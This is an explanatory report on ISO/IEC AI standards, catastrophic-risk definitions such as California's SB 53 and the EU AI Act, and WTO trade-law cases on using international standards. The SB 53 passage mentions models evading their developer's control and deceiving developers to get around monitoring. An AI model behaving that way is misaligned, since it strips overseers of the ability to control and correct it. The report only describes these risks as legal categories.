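# Do ISO and IEC AI standards cover catastrophic risk well enough to serve as international benchmarks?

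## What are the ISO and IEC AI standards, and what would it mean for them to cover catastrophic risk?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish voluntary technical standards. ISO, founded in 1947, has 169 member countries and more than 24,000 standards, on subjects from shipping containers to environmental management (Sankaran, 2025, *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*). IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. The two work together on information technology through Joint Technical Committee 1, whose subcommittee SC 42, created in 2017, writes their standards on artificial intelligence.

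ISO and IEC define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, though they note that some scholars also count the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. They sort standards by the problem each one addresses. Some make things compatible, as a common rail gauge does, and companies adopt these without much prompting. Others limit the harm one party does to others, and companies usually adopt these only under pressure from regulators, customers or concern for their own reputation. A standard on catastrophic AI risk would be of the second kind.

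### Who sits and who votes

Each country casts one vote through a national body such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) or the British Standards Institution. A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which receives documents and may comment. A domestic committee usually decides the country's position on SC 42's drafts. In India, this is a "mirror committee" called LITD 30, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS).

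ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. The subcommittee's five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. In November 2024, their convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

Individual experts draft the standards. National bodies appoint them, but in a working group they act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Sankaran says ISO draws them from industry, academia, government and consumer groups. People usually assume that companies supply most of them, since someone has to pay for their time and travel. This is plausible but hard to check. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts partly because so little public data exists on who proposed or drafted a given standard.

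Outside organisations can also join as liaisons, which may comment but not vote. SC 42's liaisons include the World Trade Organization, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that publishes guidance on frontier AI safety, is not a liaison, although its member companies can reach the working groups through national bodies.

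### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) told its members in a letter of 1 May that a single set of procedures for both organisations would enter into force on 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages in that edition of their Directives, Part 1:

- Proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve the project, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts to it.
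- Preparation. A working group writes a draft until its experts agree.
- Committee. National bodies comment for eight to sixteen weeks per draft, and the chair judges when there is consensus. A chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
- Enquiry. Every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
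- Approval. A six-week vote follows on the final text, with the same thresholds. A draft that passed enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. It does not require unanimity, and the chair may proceed over an objection. But a draft fails a formal ballot if more than a quarter of those voting oppose it, so drafters have a reason to keep to what nearly everyone can accept.

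A project lapses if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001, the best known of the AI standards, took about three years, from SC 42's approval of the project in October 2020 to publication in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, about two years into the project.

Under the new Directives, only the first edition of an ISO standard must come up for review within five years, though people often describe this as a recurring cycle. For ISO/IEC 42001, the five years end in 2028. Each time the committee confirms a standard unchanged, it can set the next review up to twelve years ahead, and the standard has no maximum lifetime. The committee can also open a revision whenever it thinks one is necessary.

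### Requirements, guidance and reports

ISO and IEC publish documents of very different force under similar titles and numbers.

Some standards contain requirements, which an auditor can check. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not what its product must achieve. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company can be certified to the standard, but not by ISO. Private certification bodies do the audits, as Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out.

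Other standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, contain only guidance. A company can follow them, but an auditor cannot certify it against them because they set no requirements.

Three lighter types of document rank below full standards. A technical specification covers a subject that is still developing, and it may contain requirements. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need. It requires only a simple majority for approval and expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A technical report is only informative, and the ISO/IEC Directives bar it from containing requirements or recommendations.

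SC 42's project lists and OIML's overview, *International Standards on AI*, describe most of the documents relevant to catastrophic risk. OIML is the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology.

| Document | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Standard, terminology | Basic AI terms and concepts |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Standard, requirements | An organisation's AI management system |
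| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Standard, requirements | Bodies that audit and certify against 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Standard, guidance | Managing AI-specific risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Standard, guidance | Assessing the impact of an AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Draft; comments closed 3 November 2026 | Designing conformity assessment schemes for AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical report | Functional safety and AI systems |
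| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | Controllability of automated AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Standard and technical report | Assessing the robustness of neural networks |

SC 42 has also balloted projects on verification and validation (2022), and on human oversight and functional safety requirements (both 2023).

The texts are mostly for sale. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for 42001, which is 51 pages long. Anyone who does not buy a copy depends on the free sample, scholars' descriptions or national adoptions. Members may republish an ISO/IEC text as their own standard, as Slovenia did with 42001 in May 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition, *Information technology* (2026).

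### Catastrophic risk and its neighbours

Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that an AI system causes mass death or comparable large-scale harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. The most exact legal definition is in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter predecessor (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

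The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Under the Act a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these:

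- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already public in much the same form do not count. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through many small events. But 50 serious injuries is a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe.

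The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, systemic risk. *AI Act Documents* reproduces the Act's definition of this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve. According to the unofficial paraphrase in *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, the risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10²⁶. The European Commission can also designate a model after an alert from its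 scientific panel, according to the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*.

The European list includes fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination can be a systemic risk. An ISO document that handles bias well could therefore cover part of the European concept without addressing catastrophic risk.

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. SB 53 once defined the term separately, but legislators folded that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The distinction is still useful because testers can look for a capability in the model itself, while the risk also depends on who has access and which safeguards are in place.

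Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but it requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

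Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing policies on these hazards before any law required it. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, tie capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and release decisions, so the company decides in advance how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. California's SB 53 makes frameworks compulsory for frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. Each must explain how it sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risk from models it runs only internally, and must review its framework every year. The first item the law lists is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so the ISO documents already have some bearing on what these developers publish.

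### Scope, obligation and evidence

Whether a standard covers catastrophic risk is really three separate questions.

Scope concerns whether someone following the document would have to consider the hazard. Loose wording about harm to society can include a biological weapon without leading anybody to test for one. This is hardest to ensure for a reader who had never thought of the hazard. Aircraft engine certification rules, for example, name birds flying into the engine as a hazard, so every manufacturer has to consider it.

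A document can cover a catastrophic hazard without requiring developers to do anything about it, so obligation needs a separate test, which is whether the text contains a requirement that a developer could fail. A requirement to have a risk assessment process passes this test, but it only governs process. Much depends on the risk criteria, which an organisation uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a developer writes its own criteria, it can meet every clause and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous. US aviation rules, by contrast, set the criterion externally by requiring that everyone aboard a full airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds.

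Evidence concerns what the developer must show, and to whom. Results from a skilled team that tried hard to draw out a dangerous capability are much better evidence about a model than the minutes of a risk meeting, which mainly show that the meeting took place. The manufacturer of a new airliner typically shows that it can be evacuated in 90 seconds by running a live evacuation in darkness, using no more than half the exits.

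A technical report cannot meet the obligation criterion, whatever risks it covers, because the procedures forbid it to contain requirements. Much the same is true of a document that contains only guidance. Either might still do well on scope and give a regulator good material to build on.

The standards should also be compared with real rules, not ideal ones. Even SB 53 lets developers define their own capability thresholds, but it also requires them to publish their framework and comply with it, with civil penalties if they do not.

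ISO wrote 42001 for organisations of any size in any industry that develop, provide or use AI. For a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, a general standard on responsibilities, records and review may be what is needed. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical work to faster partner institutions, though their case study was fairness in language models, not catastrophic risk. So 42001 could do badly on scope, obligation and evidence and still be a good standard for its own purpose. But it would then be a poor benchmark for rules on frontier models. This has some practical importance because, under world trade law, a regulation that matches a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade unless someone shows otherwise.

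## What legal weight does world trade law give to an international standard?

An ISO standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains weight in trade law from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which has been in force since 1995 and binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Only 32 governments signed its forerunner, the Standards Code of 1979, which followed a working group's conclusion that technical barriers were the largest category of non-tariff measures facing exporters. The TBT Agreement is meant to stop governments from shutting out foreign goods with product rules that only look like safety measures, while still allowing real safety measures.

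The Agreement distinguishes technical regulations, which a product must meet to be sold, from standards, which are voluntary, though customers may avoid products that don't meet them. Only governments can bring complaints under the Agreement, and only against other governments. A panel hears the complaint, and in the disputes below the parties could then appeal on points of law to the WTO's Appellate Body. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the treaty and long extracts from the two leading appeals on standards.

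### The four provisions

Under the general rule in Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, and a panel must consider how serious the consequences would be if the objective were not met. The Article lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, animals, plants and the environment, but other objectives can also be legitimate. A rule against catastrophic AI risk would fit easily under national security or human safety.

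The complaining government usually proposes an alternative that would restrict trade less, and the panel compares the two to see whether the alternative would serve the objective equally well. In US–Tuna II, Mexico proposed that the United States let tuna sellers use an international "dolphin-safe" label alongside the American one. The Appellate Body did not accept this as equivalent because the international label allowed crews to catch tuna by chasing and encircling dolphins, which can harm them even if no observer sees one die. So a complainant cannot win simply by proposing a lower level of protection. The Agreement's preamble also recognises that countries may protect health and safety at the levels they consider appropriate.

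Article 2.4 requires governments to use the relevant parts of international standards "as a basis for" their own rules where relevant standards exist or "their completion is imminent". Governments are excused if a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of achieving their objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. The wording on imminent completion matters somewhat for AI because several of SC 42's documents are still drafts, and a government cannot safely ignore a standard just because ISO has yet to publish it.

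Article 2.5 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires a government to justify any technical regulation that may significantly affect trade, if another member asks. It also creates the TBT presumption. If a regulation pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with" relevant international standards, a panel presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complainant has to prove otherwise.

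This presumption covers only the necessity test in Article 2.2. Fontanelli (2011) points out in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law* that other governments can still challenge a regulation as discriminatory even if it follows a standard. The presumption would not protect a country from such a challenge if it copied an ISO text word for word but enforced it only against imports. The EU's separate presumption of conformity benefits companies that follow a harmonised standard, not governments.

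Article 5.4 sets a parallel duty for conformity assessment. When a government requires positive assurance that products meet its rules, it must base its testing and certification procedures on relevant guides or recommendations from international standardising bodies. The exception is broader than the one in Article 2.4, at least as written. A government can depart from a guide that is inappropriate for it, for reasons that include national security and human health or safety, but it must explain why if asked.

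But Article 5 has no equivalent of the TBT presumption, so a government that follows the international guides on testing gets no explicit protection. Its procedures must still be no stricter than necessary to give it "adequate confidence" that products conform, taking account of the risks if they do not. Those risks are very large for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, which should leave room for demanding tests.

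### Following a standard and going beyond it

These provisions have a lopsided effect. Suppose an international standard requires motorcycle helmets to survive a certain impact. Country A adopts the standard as law. Country B wants fewer deaths and requires helmets to survive an impact twice as hard. Country C has no helmet law.

Country A gets the presumption under Article 2.5. Country B does not, but its law is not presumed unnecessary either, and a panel would judge it under Article 2.2 in the ordinary way. B is more vulnerable under Article 2.4. Its law keeps out helmets that meet the international standard, so an exporting country could argue that B has not used the standard as a basis. Country C faces little risk, because Article 2.4 concerns the content of technical regulations and C has none.

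Country B also has more procedural duties. Under Article 2.9, a government whose draft regulation departs from the relevant standard, or covers a subject with no standard, must notify other members if the regulation may significantly affect trade. It must point out the departures if asked and take members' comments into account. The WTO's explanation of the Agreement recommends notifying members sixty days before adoption, if possible. A government facing an urgent problem of safety or national security can adopt the regulation first and notify members immediately afterwards.

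These duties also cover technical regulations made by states and provinces. A WTO member must notify these regulations and is responsible for their compliance with Article 2. If a law like California's SB 53 counts as a technical regulation, the Agreement would apply to it even though a state passed it.

### EC–Sardines (2002): using a standard "as a basis"

From 1990, the European Communities allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru, which exports a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, challenged the rule. It relied on a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body of two United Nations agencies. The standard covers 21 species and reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, but it lets sellers use the word for the others with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

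Peru won before the panel in May 2002, and the Appellate Body upheld the result that September. The extracts in Weiler and colleagues show how the Appellate Body dealt with each part of Article 2.4.

The Appellate Body rejected the Europeans' first argument, that the Codex standard was not relevant because it covered many more species of fish than their regulation did. It held that a standard is relevant if it bears upon or relates to the regulation, and that a rule reserving a name for one species affects sellers of the others. It compared the European argument to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not relate to people under 16. This test is easy to meet, so a standard written for all kinds of AI could be relevant to a rule that concerns only the most capable models.

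The parties next disagreed about the words "as a basis for". The Europeans argued that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. The Appellate Body found no support for this in the treaty, though it declined to define "as a basis for" fully. It had already held in EC–Hormones (1998), a food safety dispute, that "based on" does not mean "conform to", so a regulation may differ somewhat from the standard. But a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot have used it as a basis. A government must also take account of every part of the standard that relates to the subject of its regulation. The European regulation plainly contradicted the standard, because it prohibited the name "Peruvian sardines", which the standard permitted.

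The law is less clear when a regulation adds to a standard without contradicting it. The Codex text allowed sellers to use a name that European law prohibited. ISO/IEC 42001, as a management system standard, does not entitle a developer to release any particular model, so a law that also required capability tests would not obviously contradict it. However, Fontanelli notes that the Appellate Body also described the required link between a regulation and a standard as a "very close and very strong relationship". He thinks this leaves little difference between using a standard as a basis and acting in accordance with it.

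The ruling on the burden of proof was the most useful one for a government with strict rules. The panel had required the Europeans to show that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, reasoning that they were relying on an exception. The Appellate Body reversed this and held that Peru, as the complainant, had to prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate for the objectives the Europeans had chosen. An effective standard can accomplish those objectives, and an appropriate one is suitable for doing so.

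The standard had to serve the European objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. Peru showed that it served all three, so Peru still won after the Appellate Body changed the legal test. The European case depended on shoppers associating the word "sardines" only with *Sardina pilchardus*, and the panel found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states.

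In a dispute over frontier AI, the complainant would have to show the same thing about an ISO standard. If the defending government's objective was to prevent mass-casualty attacks, evidence that the standard improves record-keeping would not be enough.

One less noticed ruling is that Article 2.4 also applies to regulations that were already in force when the Agreement began, so governments cannot rely on having legislated early. Another is that a document can be a standard under the Agreement even if it was adopted without consensus. The Agreement takes much of its vocabulary from a 1991 guide by ISO and IEC, whose definition of a standard includes the words "established by consensus". The Agreement's drafters left these words out, and the Appellate Body took the omission to be deliberate. It therefore seems that a government can come under pressure from a standard it voted against.

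### US–Tuna II (2012): who can write an international standard

The United States restricts which tuna products can carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rules on a definition and certification scheme from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty that took effect in 1999 among thirteen members, including the United States. The American delegation had supported the scheme, but environmental groups sued in federal court and stopped the United States from adopting it.

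The panel accepted that the AIDCP scheme was a relevant international standard, but the Appellate Body reversed this finding on 16 May 2012. It held that an international standard must come from an international standardising body, meaning one that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The AIDCP was not open in this sense because a new country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality but could not show that every country that asked would automatically get one.

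The Appellate Body was less strict about other features, as Weiler and colleagues' extracts show. A standardising body need not be a formal organisation or have standardisation as its main function, and it may have written only one standard. Whether its work is "recognised" depends on evidence such as how many countries took part and whether they accept the result. The participants' approval alone may not be enough, because the standard can create obligations for every WTO member.

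The panel had rejected Mexico's claim for a different reason. The AIDCP standard dealt with dolphins that observers saw die or suffer serious injury in the nets, but not with other effects of the chase, such as muscle injury, stress and the separation of calves from their mothers. The panel concluded that the standard alone would not be an effective or appropriate way to achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. This finding has less authority than an appeal ruling, and the Appellate Body decided the claim on the other ground. Still, the same reasoning would apply to an AI standard that dealt with ordinary product faults but left out dangerous capabilities.

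### The six principles, and why ISO and IEC qualify

To decide what openness and recognition mean, the Appellate Body turned to a decision from 2000 by the TBT Committee, on which all WTO members sit. It sets out six principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency. The body publishes its work programme and drafts, and leaves time for comments.
- Openness. Relevant bodies of all WTO members can join and take part at every stage, without discrimination.
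- Impartiality and consensus. Everyone has a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
- Effectiveness and relevance. Standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific and technical developments.
- Coherence. The body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- The development dimension. The body helps developing countries overcome obstacles to taking part.

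The panel in EC–Sardines regarded this decision as a mere statement of policy, but the Appellate Body in US–Tuna II treated it as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which can guide how judges interpret the treaty. How much guidance it gives depends on how directly one of its principles bears on the words in dispute.

The TBT Agreement does not list approved standards bodies, whereas the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names Codex and two others. An ISO or IEC publication is therefore not automatically an international standard under the TBT Agreement, but there is little doubt that the two organisations qualify. National bodies from any country can seek membership and vote on drafts, and publication requires broad agreement. The Agreement relies on ISO and IEC for its definitions, and under its code of good practice, national standards bodies are to report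 to an ISO/IEC office in Geneva. The WTO's explanation of the Agreement also describes both organisations as important in harmonising standards.

ISO and IEC have a weaker record on some of the WTO's principles for international standards than on others. The cost of taking part favours large companies and rich countries. The Appellate Body did not decide whether an international standard must be available to the public, but anyone can buy an ISO standard, so charging for it is unlikely to disqualify it.

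Effectiveness and relevance may be the hardest principle for the AI standards to meet, since work on ISO/IEC 42001 began before ChatGPT came out. A government that wants to depart from an outdated standard would probably do better to argue that the standard is ineffective or inappropriate for the government's objective than that it no longer qualifies as an international standard. Article 2.4 expressly allows the first argument, and EC–Sardines puts the burden of proof on the complaining government.

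None of these disputes depended on an ISO standard for AI or anything like it, and the later EU–Palm Oil dispute concerned biofuels, not AI.

### Australia–Tobacco Plain Packaging (2018 and 2020): when a document does not count

Australia requires tobacco products and their packaging to have a uniform appearance. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged the law. Australia relied partly on the TBT presumption, arguing that plain packaging followed the guidelines to Articles 11 and 13 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with about 180 parties. Australia said that the panel therefore had to presume the law was not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and that the complainants had failed to rebut the presumption, as Third World Network describes.

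Zhou (2019), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in the WTO Panel's Decision*, reports that the panel considered the point extensively. In its reports of 28 June 2018, the panel rejected Australia's argument. It found that the guidelines gave "important guidance" to governments introducing plain packaging as part of a wider tobacco policy, but that Australia had not demonstrated that the guidelines were a "standard" for plain packaging as the Agreement defines the term. The Center for Inter-legality Research, in *Australia — Certain Measures Concerning Trademarks* (2019), calls the panel's approach restrictive.

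The Agreement defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved for repeated use, that contains "rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes and production methods", and with which compliance is voluntary. A document that does not meet this definition is not a standard, however wide its international support. A government that wants the presumption must show that its chosen document meets the definition for the product and measure in question.

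The definition includes guidelines, so ISO/IEC 23894 is not excluded for lacking requirements that a developer could breach or an auditor could check. But the definition covers only products and related processes, and its explanatory note confirms that services are excluded. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should run itself, and it is debatable whether this is related closely enough to a product to qualify.

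Losing the presumption did Australia little harm. According to the WTO's case summary, *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*, the complainants failed to show that the law was more trade-restrictive than necessary. The law could contribute meaningfully to public health, and none of the complainants' alternatives restricted trade less. The Appellate Body upheld this outcome on 9 June 2020, though it found some errors in the panel's reasoning. So a government can defend a strict safety rule on its merits without any international standard behind it, but it has to be ready to argue about evidence. Part of the appeal concerned the statistics on whether plain packaging worked.

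### Do standards become binding?

Some scholars think that trade law has made voluntary standards binding. They argue that Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement contains the word "shall", so a government that breaches it violates a treaty. One of them, the trade lawyer Robert Howse, has described the agreement as a new device for creating international legal norms.

Fontanelli disagrees that international standards are really binding under WTO law. If they were, a government would be in breach for falling short of a standard as well as for exceeding it. In practice, he argues, WTO law uses standards only to limit how protective a country's rules can be, never to set a minimum. Exporters seldom mind lax rules abroad, because such rules do not keep their products out, so their governments have no reason to bring a case. Standards that experts wrote as a minimum level of safety thus become a rough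 maximum. In a trade dispute, a standard serves only as an agreed measure of the least trade-restrictive way to achieve a given goal.

Howse disagrees, arguing that the duty to use standards is also enforceable against looser regulations. Joost Pauwelyn, another trade lawyer whom Fontanelli discusses, sees some support for this in the treaty's wording, but concedes that the result would be odd, because the WTO would be telling a country to restrict trade more.

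The decisions mostly support Fontanelli's view. In EC–Hormones, the Appellate Body declined to assume that governments had meant to make voluntary food standards obligatory. It also held that a government does not take on the burden of proof just by departing from such a standard. EC–Sardines applied the same rule on proof to technical regulations. The United States did not have to use the dolphin standard, even though it had helped to create it. Australia won its case even though no recognised standard supported its position.

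EC–Sardines is also the best evidence for the opposing view. The European regulation was unlawful because it contradicted a voluntary standard, and the panel recommended that the Europeans bring it into line. For a government that wants stricter rules, a standard used this way is effectively a binding ceiling, although Fontanelli is right that this does not turn the standard into law.

There are also few decisions to draw on. By October 2011, Fontanelli could list only a handful of disputes involving the TBT Agreement. In one, over clove cigarettes, both sides agreed that there was no relevant international standard for the purposes of the presumption. The possibility of a dispute may influence governments more than the rulings do. Japan allegedly lowered its pesticide standards, which had been more protective than Codex required, to avoid litigation with New Zealand or the United States.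 That example comes from food safety and is only an allegation, but better evidence would be hard to find because governments rarely announce that they have weakened a rule to avoid being sued.

How much an AI standard would restrain a government that wants stricter rules depends heavily on the standard's content. If the standard did not address biological weapons, a complainant would struggle to prove that it was an effective way to prevent their misuse. The complainant would have a better argument if the standard addressed them briefly and set weak safeguards, so such a standard might restrain the government more than one that omitted them.

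## Could a country be stopped from setting stricter frontier AI rules than ISO does?

Suppose a country bars the sale of any large general-purpose AI model until it passes an approved laboratory's test of whether it can help people make biological weapons. A foreign developer with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, refuses to have its model tested. Its government complains to the WTO that the certificate should suffice.

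No WTO panel has ruled on a case like this. The exporting country would probably lose the argument about ISO/IEC 42001, largely because of how a panel treated four ISO standards in a 2024 dispute over palm oil. It would have a better chance of showing that the importing country had designed or run its tests unfairly. Even if it won, the panel could only recommend that the importing country bring its law into line with WTO rules, not strike the law down. If the importing country refused, the exporting country could ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

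### Is the law a technical regulation?

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires countries to use international standards only for technical regulations, so the exporting country must first show that the stricter rule is one. Under the Appellate Body's test, a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, lay down characteristics of the product, and be mandatory. According to Azevedo's *From Transparency to Standards* (2025), Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) concluded that the EU AI Act passes this test because the Act applies to products that use AI, sets their characteristics according to risk, and is binding.

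The biological weapons law should pass more easily, because whether a model can help with a weapon is a fact about the model, much as lead content is a fact about paint. The laboratory test is a conformity assessment procedure, which comes separately under Article 5, and the exporting country could challenge it as well.

It is less clear that the TBT Agreement covers rules on how developers behave. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, none of which is a feature of a model. The agreement extends to "related processes and production methods", but in EC–Seals, a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body held that a method must have a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics to count as related. A duty to protect whistleblowers probably lacks this connection, but a rule that developers must filter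 dangerous biology out of their training data probably has it, since filtering changes what the model can do.

If a rule on conduct falls outside the Agreement, an exporting country cannot use Article 2.4 against it. This is a problem for the exporting country because ISO/IEC 42001 is also about conduct and may not count as a standard under the Agreement for the same reason.

### EU–Palm Oil (Malaysia): four ISO standards against a stricter rule

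The closest precedent concerns diesel made from palm oil. The disputed EU directive required member states to get at least 14% of the energy used in transport from renewable sources by 2030. Biofuels made from food and feed crops could supply no more than 7%. The EU was worried about indirect land-use change, which happens when a farmer switches a field from food to fuel and someone elsewhere clears a forest or drains a peat bog to grow the missing food, releasing carbon. The directive therefore phased out counting biofuels with a high risk of such change towards the target by the end of 2030.

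The European Commission classed a crop as high-risk if its worldwide area had grown by more than 1% and more than 100,000 hectares a year since 2008, and if more than 10% of that growth was on carbon-rich land. Only palm oil met both criteria. The Commission estimated that 45% of palm oil's expansion had been into forest and 23% into wetlands, compared with 8% and 0% for soybeans. Companies could still sell palm diesel in Europe, but few would buy it if it did not count towards the target.

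Malaysia, a large exporter, challenged the EU's rule at the WTO. The EU replied that the rule was not a technical regulation because it did not ban anything. The panel disagreed, holding that the Agreement also covers conditions for access to one segment of a market. By the same reasoning, the Agreement would still apply if a country allowed untested AI models onto the market but barred them from hospitals and power grids.

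Malaysia's argument under Article 2.4 relied on four ISO standards. ISO 14040 and 14044 set out life cycle assessment, a method of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. ISO 14067 applies this method to carbon footprints, and ISO 13065 covers the sustainability of bioenergy. None of them includes indirect land-use change in its calculations, so Malaysia concluded that the EU was contradicting the standards by regulating it.

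Malaysia's best evidence was a sentence in ISO 14067, according to which indirect land-use change "should be included" in carbon footprint studies "once an internationally agreed procedure exists". Malaysia took this to mean that nobody should count it before then. The panel found several problems with this reading:

- The sentence would need to say "only once", and "shall" instead of "should", to have the meaning Malaysia gave it.
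- It appears in a note, and under ISO and IEC's own drafting rules a note cannot contain requirements.
- Other clauses require emissions from indirect land-use change to be documented separately "if calculated", so the drafters evidently expected that some users would calculate them.

ISO 13065 covers only direct effects that are measurable and under the operator's control. ISO 14040 describes life cycle assessment as one of several techniques, and not always the best. The WTO panel concluded that the four standards left out indirect land-use change but did not stop a regulator from addressing it in its own way.

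The panel then asked whether the standards were "relevant" to Malaysia's claim. Everyone agreed that they were international standards, and they plainly applied to biofuels and sustainability. But the panel held that a standard has to bear on the specific requirement under challenge, not just on the same product or general subject. The EU's requirement was about indirect land-use change, which the standards did not cover, so they were not relevant and the claim failed at the first step.

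### Is ISO/IEC 42001 relevant?

After the palm oil ruling, general AI standards are much less likely to count as relevant to a law on frontier models than they seemed after EC–Sardines. The challenged requirement in the hypothetical law is a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. It applies to the same companies and the same broad subject but sets no test of this kind, so the claim should fail on the palm oil panel's reading.

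The exporting country could still argue that biological misuse is one of the risks a certified developer has to manage, so the standard does bear on the requirement. ISO's bioenergy standard expressly leaves out indirect effects, but a general standard on managing AI risk has no such gap in its stated coverage. The strength of this argument depends on the wording of 42001 and on whether a panel thinks a general duty to manage risk addresses every particular risk.

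A later panel could also read "relevant" more broadly, since WTO panels are not strictly bound by each other's rulings. But the palm oil panel did not present its approach as new. It pointed out that in EC–Sardines, both the standard and the European regulation covered what sellers could call the fish. In US–Tuna II, both the standard and the American rule covered which fishing methods were compatible with a dolphin-safe label.

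The protection this gives a strict regulator may not last. The WTO panel agreed with an earlier panel that Article 2.4 is "not a static obligation", so governments must reassess their regulations when standards bodies adopt or revise standards. If SC 42 published a standard on testing for dangerous capabilities in 2029, that standard would be relevant to the biological weapons law even on the narrow reading. The importing country could then be in breach even if it had not changed its law.

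### Was it used as a basis, and would it work?

If a panel found ISO/IEC 42001 relevant, the exporting country would then have to show that the importing country had not used it as a basis for the law. This would be easy if the law ignored the standard. But the law could accept a 42001 certificate as evidence that a developer keeps records and has assigned responsibilities, and also require the biological test. The test would add to the standard without contradicting it, though the case law has not settled whether that is always enough to count as using the standard as a basis.

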